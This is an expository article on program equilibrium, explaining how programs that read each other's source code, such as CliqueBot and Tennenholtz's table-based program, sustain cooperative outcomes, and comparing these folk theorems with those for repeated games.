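# Folk theorems for program equilibrium, and why they permit unfair and miscoordinated outcomes

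## Games played by programs that read each other

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code and then picks an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, but the economist Ariel Rubinstein had described much the same set-up in 1998. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, who works on such games at Carnegie Mellon University, dates the first proposal to about 1984 and counts roughly three later reinventions.

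The set-up is attractive because programs can make players cooperate in games where ordinary game theory predicts that they will not. Explaining how this works, and what the drawbacks are, requires a few standard concepts.

### The base game

The base game is the ordinary game whose actions the programs choose. It is one-shot, meaning that the players act once, at the same time, with no later round in which to reward or retaliate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define it formally in the usual way, as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player i, and a payoff function u_i that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over its own actions, such as cooperating with probability 0.7. Players judge a mixed strategy by its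 average payoff.

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the traditional numbers, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also use them in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, where language models write the programs. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only her own.

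An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. An efficient outcome can still be unfair. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, which is efficient because any change that helps the cooperator leaves the defector worse off.

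Chicken has a different difficulty. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare.

| Chicken | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best to swerve if the other dares (earning 1 instead of 0) and to dare if the other swerves (4 instead of 3). The game therefore has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other swerves. Both are efficient, but each driver prefers the one in which she dares. A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies. If player 2 swerves with probability q, player 1 earns an average of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q by swerving and 4q by daring. These are equal at q = 1/2, so it is an equilibrium for both drivers to choose by tossing a fair coin. Each then averages 2, less than the 3 each would get if both swerved. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium,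 because either driver would gain by daring instead.

### Minimax values and feasible payoffs

A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she makes her best reply to their strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 2 cooperates with probability q, player 1's best reply is to defect, which earns her 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Player 2 minimizes this by never cooperating, so player 1's minimax value is 1. In Chicken, if player 2 swerves with probability q, player 1 gets 1 + 2q by swerving and 4q by daring. The larger of these is smallest at q = 0, when player 2 always dares. Player 1's best reply is then to swerve, so her minimax value is again 1.

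A player's maximin value is the highest average payoff she can guarantee whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 1, while cooperating with probability p guarantees only 1 − p, her payoff against a defector. In Chicken, a driver who swerves with probability p averages p against one who dares and 4 − p against one who swerves. Her worst case is p, which she maximizes by always swerving (p = 1), guaranteeing her 1. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, call this kind of play safe and note as a drawback that two safe players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect.

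So the minimax and maximin values are both 1 in both games. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the two values are equal in every two-player game with mixed strategies, but with three or more players the maximin value can be lower. The games differ in what a player risks by holding an opponent down to 1. A player who defects as a punishment is doing what suits her anyway, whereas a driver who dares as a punishment gets 0 if the other driver also dares.

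A pair of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each player at least her minimax value. It is feasible if some strategies in the base game produce it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes feasible payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently from those that require correlated randomization, as when both players act on the same coin toss.

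It helps to picture the feasible payoffs on a graph, with player 1's payoff along the horizontal axis and player 2's up the vertical. The four cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma become the corners of a kite: (1, 1) at the lower left, (3, 3) at the upper right, and (0, 5) and (5, 0) at the sides. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are

u1 = 1 − p + 4q − pq and u2 = 1 − q + 4p − pq.

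As p and q run from 0 to 1, these pairs fill the kite. The players can reach (2.5, 2.5), halfway between the two side corners, without a shared coin if each cooperates about 63 per cent of the time. The feasible set of Chicken is a similar kite with corners (0, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), which independent lotteries also fill. In some other games, correlated lotteries reach payoffs that independent ones cannot.

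Individual rationality excludes every point that gives either player less than 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (4⅓, 1) and (1, 4⅓). In Chicken, the corners are (1, 1), (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The last two are the payoffs of the two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and the swerver gets exactly her minimax value. The efficient points in each region lie along the two upper-right edges, which meet at (3, 3).

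### The program game

Now let player 1 submit a program p1 and player 2 a program p2. Running p1 with the text of p2 as its input yields an action p1(p2), and running p2 on the text of p1 yields p2(p1). The payoffs come from the base game. In the notation of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), player i receives

u_i(p1(p2), p2(p1)).

The pair is a program equilibrium if, for every alternative program p1′ that player 1 could submit,

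u1(p1(p2), p2(p1)) ≥ u1(p1′(p2), p2(p1′)),

and the same holds for player 2. The alternative p1′ appears twice on the right-hand side, and everything new about program games comes from the second appearance. In the base game, a player who deviates changes her own action and the other player's action stays put. In the program game she also changes the text that the other program reads, so the other program may act differently.

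A program can ignore what it reads and always defect. Two such programs form a program equilibrium, because a player facing a constant program, one that always plays the same action, is in the same position as in the base game. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium without lotteries in the base game is also an equilibrium of the program game, with constant programs playing the actions. The program game also has other equilibria. The standard example uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of CliqueBot are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 3 each.

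Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, separate the game between the programs from the higher-level game between their designers. The equilibrium condition applies to the designers, who have payoffs and choose which programs to submit. CliqueBot, for example, doesn't maximise anything; it compares its opponent's source code with its own and acts on the result.

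Models also differ in where they allow randomisation. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits one program, which may output a lottery over actions. In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, players can randomise when choosing a "commitment device", but the device always outputs a definite action.

A program's owner cares about the other player's action, but the program responds to the other program's text because promises about actions can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments,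 and if one commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome is. When each player's rule instead assigns an action to every possible text of the other's rule, the two texts determine exactly one outcome.

In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's model, players commit to reaction functions, which map the other player's action to one's own. An outcome counts only if it is consistent with both functions, and where no consistent outcome exists, they set the payoff at minus infinity. This game is much smaller than one played with programs. When both players have two actions, each has only four reaction functions to choose from, while the number of possible programs is unlimited.

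### Programs that never halt

Even a rule that takes text as its input can fail to produce an action. Consider a copycat program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that runs the opponent's program on the copycat's own text and then copies the resulting action. This works against a program that always plays the same action, but when two copycats meet, each run starts another run without end, and neither program ever reaches an action. The payoffs are then undefined, so there is no way to determine whether either player could gain by deviating.

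Nobody can write a general test that identifies in advance the programs that never halt. Rubinstein proves a version of this result in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998): no machine can determine, for every opponent, whether that opponent will halt when given the machine's description as input. Modellers therefore have to decide by assumption how to treat programs that may not halt.

Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which she plays if her machine runs for ever or prints something that is not an action. He admits that the choice of default is arbitrary, but it can matter a good deal. Two copycats would earn 1 each if the default were to defect and 3 each if it were to cooperate. Rubinstein's own example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. In that game, a machine that makes a best reply to every opposing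 machine exists when the players' default actions coincide, but not when they differ.

Tennenholtz restricts the programming language instead. His programs can assign values to variables, compare two items, branch with if-then-else, and issue a command that plays a given lottery and stops. The language has no loops and no instruction for running another program, so every program halts. A player who submits a malformed program receives a payoff worse than any in the base game. Tennenholtz adds that richer languages would work equally well, as long as every program reaches an action regardless of what the others submit. Programs in his language can compare texts, but they cannot run their opponents, which rules out copycats and any other program that works that way.

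Later authors who want such programs needed a looser rule. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which each program halts on every other. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and compare an equilibrium program only with alternatives that halt with probability 1 against the other players' programs.

### What the model represents

Tennenholtz had delegation to software in mind. He mentions the simple agents that bid on eBay on users' behalf, and his Prisoner's Dilemma concerns two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to public use. Oesterheld, in the interview with Filan, imagines a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that decides its donations, so that other donors' systems can respond to it. He concedes that such two-way transparency is currently rare. Software already trades against software in financial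 markets, but traders' interests are close to opposed and they hide their code. An auctioneer may publish the rule that picks the winner, but then only the auctioneer's side is transparent.

Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and usually hold money, come closer to this setting. According to *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), their contents are public on most blockchains, and a creator can't control her contract once she has deployed it. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) treat the choice of a contract as a move in the game because the contracts can reason about one another.

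The model can also describe situations without computers. Critch and colleagues imagine companies that read each other's bylaws, and Kalai and colleagues imagine a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, clients who both hire flexible lawyers get 3 each, and a client who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1. The model fits these cases least well because it assumes that the text each program reads is complete, accurate and binding, but bylaws do not execute themselves and a lawyer can misjudge her opponent.

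Under those assumptions, the example of the flexible lawyers shows that conditional commitments can sustain (3, 3) in a game whose only Nash equilibrium is (1, 1). The two kites also contain other payoffs, including some at which one player does far better than the other. The theorems of Rubinstein and Tennenholtz establish which of these payoffs some pair of programs can sustain in equilibrium.

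## How Rubinstein's and Tennenholtz's theorems are proved

Rubinstein's and Tennenholtz's proofs both build on CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. When both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, even one that always cooperates, the other's CliqueBot defects and she earns at most 1, so she has no reason to switch.

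The proofs extend this to other games using a target profile and punishment strategies. The target profile is the set of strategies that the programs play when they all pass each other's checks. A punishment strategy is what a program plays when another player's program fails its check. For CliqueBot, the target profile is mutual cooperation and the punishment strategy is to defect.

### Predecessors of CliqueBot

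Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave CliqueBot its name because it cooperates only with a clique of identical programs. R. P. McAfee had already described the program in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found it independently and called it the MIRROR strategy.

Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperation. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation should reach the same decision, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each should cooperate. This argument treats one player's choice as if it also determined the other's, which raises questions about free will and backwards causation. Howard avoided these questions by replacing the players with programs.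 He took from the game theorist Ken Binmore the idea of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text as a single number, so anyone who reads a player's number can recover that player's program. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once, with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Suppose five entrants always defect and five are copies of MIRROR. A defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, so it scores 9. A copy of MIRROR earns 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, so it scores 13. In earlier, real tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, one entry tried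 to recognise its twin from the first 56 moves, but a program that can read its opponent's text can do this before any moves are played.

Howard argues that a program could compare only the subroutine that each side uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. He is replying to the objection that two players with the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma.

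Rubinstein arrives at the same program by comparing three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" doesn't determine what happens when both players follow that rule. "I cooperate because my opponent would otherwise defect" requires the player to know her opponent's intentions, which depend on what she does. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" has neither problem if a program can tell whether its opponent is like it.

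### How a program recognises its own text

Rubinstein's machines receive the opponent's text as input, but not their own, so a machine can't simply compare the two. It also can't store a complete copy of its own text, because the program would have to contain both the copy and the instructions for using it, and would therefore be longer than itself.

Rubinstein solves the problem with a machine that stores part of its text and works out the rest. In paraphrase, it has four commands, and the "tape" is the machine's memory:

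1. Write this text on the tape: (here follows the full text of commands 2, 3 and 4).
2. Check that the opponent's program has four commands and that its last three match what is on the tape.
3. Check that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write exactly that text on the tape.
4. If both checks succeed, cooperate. If not, defect.

Let W be the text of the last three commands. The only program that passes both checks begins with an instruction to write W and continues with W itself, which is exactly the machine's own text. W appears in the program twice, once as data and once as instructions. W doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because commands 2 and 3 refer to it only as the contents of the tape.

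Howard prints a working 37-line version in the programming language BASIC. The first 18 lines are the executable code, the next 18 repeat the same text as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through its stored data twice. It first compares each stored line with the corresponding line of the opponent's program. It then puts the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the result with the second half of the opponent's program. If every line matches, it reports that the two programs are the same.

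The economists Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, do the same thing with arithmetic. Their players write contracts instead of programs, and each contract maps the Gödel number of the other player's contract to an action. Write [c] for the Gödel number of a text c, and ⟨x⟩ for the text whose number is x. Now take a template with a blank x:

c_x(n) = C if n = [⟨x⟩(x)], and D otherwise.

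Here n is the Gödel number of the other player's contract, and ⟨x⟩(x) is the text numbered x with x written into its blank. The template becomes a contract when its blank is filled with the template's own number, [c_x]. In that contract, ⟨x⟩(x) is the template with [c_x] in its blank, which is the contract itself. The contract therefore cooperates if and only if n is the contract's own Gödel number. Since no two texts share a number, it defects against every other contract.

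These constructions are instances of a general result, Kleene's recursion theorem. It implies that for anything a program can do with a text it receives, some program does the same thing with its own text. Tennenholtz doesn't need the theorem, because his language has a keyword, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program in which it appears. The computer that runs the programs has all their texts, so it can replace the keyword with the right one.

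Self-recognition is enough when both players should do the same thing. If the target profile has player 1 dare and player 2 swerve, the players need different instructions, so each program has to recognise a partner that isn't identical to it. Howard points out that a small change to his algorithm produces two programs that recognise each other but not themselves. The two programs can have the same text apart from a numeral at the start, 1 or 2. Each program reconstructs its own text as before, switches the numeral, and compares the result with the opponent's text. Peters and Szentes give the example of tax treaties in which one state fully exempts the other's residents if the other partly exempts the first state's residents. Each state's law has to refer to the other's.

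### Enforceable outcomes

Rubinstein's theorem is about two players who each submit a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He calls this a machine game. The machines don't randomise, so an outcome is a pair of definite actions (a1*, a2*), one for each player. He calls the outcome enforceable if, for each player i, the other player j has some action pj* such that

u_i(pj*, a_i) ≤ u_i(a1*, a2*) for every action a_i of player i.

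An outcome is enforceable if each player has a single action that would prevent the other from doing better than in that outcome. By the theorem, every enforceable outcome of the base game is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game.

Rubinstein leaves the proof as an exercise, in which the reader constructs two machines m1* and m2* that recognise each other. If m1* receives the text of m2*, it plays a1*, and if it receives anything else, it plays the punishment p1*. The machine m2* does the same with the roles reversed. When the players submit these two machines, the outcome is (a1*, a2*). If player 1 submits a different machine, player 2's machine plays p2*, and by the definition of enforceability no action of player 1 against p2* earns her more than (a1*, a2*) does. This also holds if her machine never halts, because Rubinstein then has her take a default action, which is one of the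 actions a_i in the definition.

An outcome is enforceable exactly when it gives each player at least her minimax value in the game without lotteries. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that value is 1 for both players. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore enforceable, but the outcomes in which only one player defects are not, because they give the cooperator 0. In Chicken the value is also 1 for both players, so the outcomes with payoffs (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4) are enforceable and the crash is not.

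In other games, such as Matching Pennies, nothing is enforceable. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and otherwise player 2 wins.

| Matching Pennies | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whichever side player 2 shows, player 1 has a reply that gives her 1, so no single action by player 2 can keep her below 1. The same holds with the roles reversed. An enforceable outcome would therefore have to give both players 1, which is impossible because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero.

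The theorem doesn't cover such a game, but the machine game may still have an equilibrium. Rubinstein shows how to build a copycat machine, which runs its opponent and copies the result. Suppose that player 1 submits this machine in Matching Pennies and that both players' default action is heads. If player 2's machine shows heads or tails, player 1's machine shows the same and wins. If player 2 submits a machine that tries to predict player 1's action and do the opposite, neither machine halts, both players show heads by default, and player 1 wins again. Player 2 loses whatever she submits and player 1 can't do better than win, so the copycat machine forms an equilibrium with any machine. If the players' default actions differed, player 2 could win every time by submitting the machine that tries to do the opposite of player 1's action.

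The outcome of this equilibrium isn't enforceable, so the converse of Rubinstein's theorem, that every equilibrium outcome is enforceable, is false. Rubinstein neither claims the converse nor discusses this counterexample, which combines his copying machine with his rule about default actions. In Matching Pennies, a player who can't randomise can guarantee herself only −1, but an outcome is enforceable only if it gives her 1. The theorem doesn't settle whether outcomes that give her a payoff between −1 and 1 can occur in equilibrium.

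### A program for any number of players

Tennenholtz allows programs to output lotteries. His command DO(x, y) plays the first action with probability x and the second with probability y, and the computer draws the action only when it executes the command. An opponent who reads the program can learn the probabilities but not the result of the draw. In Matching Pennies, a program that tosses a fair coin therefore guarantees its player an average payoff of 0, whatever the opposing program does. Both players' minimax values fall from 1 to 0, so the payoffs (0, 0) are individually rational.

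Tennenholtz's first theorem covers the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players submit a program that cooperates, written DO(1, 0), if the two programs are identical, and otherwise defects, written DO(0, 1). As with CliqueBot, a player who submits a different program gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation. This argument works for any payoffs that make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

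The second theorem covers every finite game with any number n of players. Each player i has what Tennenholtz calls a threat point, which is her minimax value:

v_i = min over s_−i of max over s_i of u_i(s_i, s_−i).

Here s_i is player i's strategy and s_−i lists the strategies of the other players, who randomise independently. The theorem is that any strategy profile giving every player i a payoff of at least v_i is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

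All the players submit the same program, which begins by filling in an n-by-n table X. For two different players i and j, the entry X(i, j) is the lottery that player j should play to punish player i. Together, the punishments in row i hold player i down to v_i. Each diagonal entry X(i, i) is player i's part of the target profile, which player i should play if nobody deviates.

The program then compares its own text with the text of each other player's program, one at a time. If player k's text differs, it plays its own player's punishment for k from the table and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its own player's entry on the diagonal. Each copy uses the keyword MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player who submitted it, to choose its column of the table. Players can therefore submit identical texts and still take different actions.

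In Chicken with the target (3, 3), the program looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

```
X(1,2) := dare
X(2,1) := dare
X(1,1) := swerve
X(2,2) := swerve
if MY INDEX is not 1 and P1 differs from MY PROGRAM:
    play X(1, MY INDEX) and stop
if MY INDEX is not 2 and P2 differs from MY PROGRAM:
    play X(2, MY INDEX) and stop
play X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX) and stop
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two players' programs. Suppose both players submit this program. Player 1's copy skips the first test because its index is 1. In the second test, player 2's text is the same as its own, so it reaches the last line and plays X(1, 1), which is to swerve. Player 2's copy passes over both tests in the same way and also swerves, so each player earns 3.

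If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's copy detects the difference in its first test and plays X(1, 2), which is to dare. The table below shows the result for several programs player 1 might submit while player 2 keeps hers.

| Player 1's program | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program above | swerves | swerves | 3, 3 |
| Always swerve | swerves | dares | 1, 4 |
| Always dare | dares | dares | 0, 0 |
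| Toss a fair coin | swerves half the time | dares | 0.5, 2 |
| The program above with an extra semicolon | dares | dares | 0, 0 |

Daring would have earned a driver more in the base game, but here the other driver's program reads the new text and dares too. Against a driver who dares, no deviation earns player 1 more than her minimax value of 1, and the same is true for player 2 because the game is symmetric.

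The extra semicolon doesn't affect the program's logic, but each copy now detects that the other's text differs from its own, and both drivers crash. The theorem still holds, since it only requires that no player gain by deviating, but this fragility limits what we can conclude from it about programs written by different people.

The general proof follows the same steps. If player i deviates, every other player's program detects the deviation and plays its part of the punishment for i. Player i then earns at most v_i, which is no more than the target profile gives her. The program punishes only the first deviator on its list, which is enough because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. Barasz and colleagues mention later work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that also withstand deviations by coalitions.

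The players only need to change the table to reach another target. For the payoffs (4, 1), they set X(1, 1) to dare and leave the other entries alone. Player 2 then earns 1 by submitting the program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so she doesn't gain by deviating.

Real computers store probabilities to a finite number of binary digits, as Tennenholtz acknowledges, so they can only approximate some lotteries. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player must choose each action with probability exactly 1/3 to hold her opponent to the minimax value. No finite binary fraction equals 1/3, so the rounding error lets the opponent earn slightly more than that value by deviating. The programs also randomise independently, so Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover payoffs that require a joint lottery. Celik and Peters point out in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that the commitment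 devices Kalai and colleagues describe do reach such payoffs in two-player games.

### Minimax and maximin with three players

For two players who can use lotteries, the theorem covers every feasible payoff above the maximin value, the amount that a player can guarantee herself, because the maximin and minimax values are then equal. With three or more players, this can fail because the minimax value can be higher than the maximin value, and a small example shows by how much.

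Player 1 chooses T or B, and players 2 and 3 each choose L or R. Player 1 gets 0 if she chooses T and the others both choose L, or if she chooses B and the others both choose R. Otherwise she gets 1. To punish her, players 2 and 3 have to guess what she will do and make the same choice as each other.

Suppose that they randomise independently, with player 2 choosing L with probability a and player 3 choosing L with probability b. Player 1 then averages

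1 − ab from T, and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) from B.

She picks the larger payoff, so the punishers want to make the smaller of ab and (1 − a)(1 − b) as large as possible. The product of these two numbers is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b). Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller number is at most 1/4. Player 1 can therefore always get at least 3/4. The punishers hold her to exactly 3/4 when each tosses a fair coin, so her minimax value is 3/4.

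Now suppose the punishers share a coin toss that player 1 can't see. They both choose L on heads and both choose R on tails. T and B then each give player 1 a payoff of 0 half the time, so she averages 1/2.

This is also the most she can guarantee. If she chooses T with probability p, her expected payoff is 1 − p if the other two both choose L and p if they both choose R. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so her maximin value is 1/2. The two values are equal because punishers who share a hidden coin act like a single opponent, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies.

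The maximin value is therefore the right threshold when punishers can coordinate in secret. Tennenholtz's programs can't do this, so his threshold for player 1 is 3/4. A random sequence that every program can read wouldn't help the punishers, because player 1's program could use it to pick whichever of T and B is safe. Cooper and colleagues give their programs such a sequence and still define individual rationality by the minimax value against independent punishers.

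Suppose that players 2 and 3 receive the same payoff whatever happens, so they are willing to play any strategy. Suppose also that in the target profile, player 1 chooses T and each of the others chooses L with a probability of about 63 per cent. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.6, which is above her maximin value but below her minimax value. If the players submitted Tennenholtz's program with this target, player 1 would gain by deviating, because she would still get 3/4 when punished.

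### Whether other payoffs can be equilibria

Tennenholtz concludes from his second theorem that a payoff can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. His printed proof shows that every feasible and individually rational payoff can arise in a program equilibrium, but it does not show the converse.

Equilibrium payoffs are feasible because the programs output independent lotteries over the actions of the base game. With two players, they are also individually rational. Each player can submit a constant program that plays her maximin strategy whatever the other program is. This guarantees her at least her maximin value, which equals her minimax value in a two-player game, so no equilibrium can give her less.

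With three players, the same argument only shows that each player's equilibrium payoff is at least her maximin value. For player 1 in the example above, that value is 1/2, but the claim requires 3/4. The gap matters if players 2 and 3 can tailor their punishment to the program that player 1 submits. Suppose they could run her program and read the probabilities in its output. If it chose T at least half the time, both would choose L, and otherwise both would choose R. Either way, her expected payoff would be at most 1/2. The punishers wouldn't need a shared coin to coordinate, because they would both be reading the same program.

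The grammar in the appendix to Tennenholtz's paper rules this out. A condition in his language can only test whether two items are equal or unequal, and the items are whole program texts, player numbers, lotteries, and variables that contain lotteries. A program can't examine parts of another program's text or run that program.

This restriction supplies the missing half of the proof, although Tennenholtz doesn't spell it out. Suppose that player 1 considers deviating from an equilibrium of the three-player game by submitting a different program. The other two programs can test only whether her new text is identical to player 2's or player 3's, so they respond to every text that differs from both with the same fixed lotteries, s2 and s3. Player 1 can therefore submit a constant program that plays her best reply to s2 and s3, adding a redundant semicolon if the text happens to match one of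 the others. Since s2 and s3 are independent, this gives her at least her minimax value of 3/4, so she would deviate from any equilibrium that gave her less. The same reasoning works for any number of players, so Tennenholtz's claim is correct for his language.

This need not be true for other languages. Tennenholtz remarks that his choice of language loses no generality, which is true for the equilibria he constructs, since they only require programs that can compare texts and play lotteries. But if players 2 and 3 could run player 1's program, the target that pays her 0.6 would be an equilibrium. Her own program would play T, and the others would play their part of the target if they found that program's text and the tailored punishment if they found any other. Any deviation that halted against their programs would earn her at most 1/2. Cooper and colleagues restate Tennenholtz's theorem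 as an "if and only if", subject to his restrictions on the programs. They mention the restrictions as a way to avoid problems with programs that don't halt, but with three or more players the restrictions also determine which payoffs can be equilibria.

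## How the result compares with the folk theorems for repeated games

Game theorists knew for years that players who play a game repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome, and they called this result the folk theorem because nobody could say who had proved it first. Tennenholtz's theorem shares the name because it covers nearly the same payoffs, but it relies on different assumptions.

### Cooperation between patient players

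In a repeated game, the same players play the base game in round after round, and everyone sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Players usually care less about later rounds. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures this: a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now. To compare the results with the base game, theorists use the discounted average

(1 − δ) × (first payoff + δ × second payoff + δ² × third payoff + …),

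which is 3 for a player who gets 3 in every round.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, consider any feasible payoffs that give every player more than her minimax value. If the players discount the future little enough, some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game gives them these payoffs on average. In the proof, the players keep to the target strategies until someone deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to her minimax value forever. A deviator may gain for one round, but if she is patient enough, her losses in later rounds outweigh that gain.

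In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this strategy is known as grim trigger. A player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. If both players use it, each gets 3 per round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, so her average is

5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ.

A deviator's average payoff is no more than 3 if δ is at least 1/2. With δ = 0.9, for example, she averages 1.4, but with δ = 0.3 she averages 3.8 and should defect. A harsher punishment wouldn't help impatient players sustain cooperation, because nobody can hold a player below 1 in this game.

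The argument also needs the game to have no known last round. If the players know which round is the last, they will both defect in it, since no punishment can follow. Defecting in the round before then can't be punished either, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. A program game has only one round, yet two copies of CliqueBot cooperate in it.

### Reading code instead of watching moves

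The two kinds of game match up as follows.

| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| What players respond to | Past actions | Source code |
| When a deviator suffers | In later rounds | In the same round |
| What she gains first | One round's extra payoff | Nothing |
| What the threat depends on | Patience | Programs that bind their owners |

The third row shows why Tennenholtz's theorem has no discount factor. A player who defects against grim trigger gets 5 before the other player can react. Against CliqueBot, which reads her program before it acts, she never gets the 5, so her patience doesn't matter.

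The resemblance is even closer for programs that run each other instead of comparing source code. Cooper and colleagues analyse nested simulations, treating each level of nesting much like a round of a repeated game.

### Why repeated games need credible threats

The punishment in grim trigger is mutual defection, which is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Other punishments can hurt the player who carries them out. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third action, attack. A player who attacks gets −1 whatever the other does, and a player who is attacked gets 0 if she cooperates or defects. Each player's minimax value then falls from 1 to 0, because the other can attack.

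The folk theorem above then covers payoffs such as (0.6, 4.6), which give player 1 less than mutual defection would. To sustain them, player 2 threatens to attack forever if player 1 deviates. But if player 1 does deviate and defects from then on, player 2 gets −1 per round by attacking and 1 by defecting. She therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, so player 1 need not believe it.

Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out such threats, because if the threat works, nobody deviates and player 2 never has to attack. Game theorists therefore often require subgame perfection, which means the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players reach only if someone deviates.

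According to Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, the first published folk theorem may be James Friedman's from 1971. Friedman's players respond to a deviation by playing a Nash equilibrium of the base game for ever. This threat is credible, since no player can gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium on her own. But it only supports payoffs that are higher for every player than the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the base game. In the game with attacks, each player must therefore get more than 1, so Friedman's theorem doesn't cover (0.6, 4.6).

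Fudenberg and Maskin close this gap for two players by making the punishment temporary. After a deviation, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the target. If either player breaks off the punishment early, it starts again.

In the game with attacks, one round of mutual attack is enough punishment to sustain the target (3, 3). A player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 immediately but gets −1 instead of 3 in the next round. She discounts that loss of 4 to 4δ, so she won't defect if δ is at least 1/2. If she defects instead of attacking in the punishment round, she gains 1 by getting 0 instead of −1, but she then faces another round of attacks instead of mutual cooperation and again loses 4δ. She therefore carries out the punishment if δ is at least 1/4. Targets close to a player's minimax value require more patience and a longer punishment.

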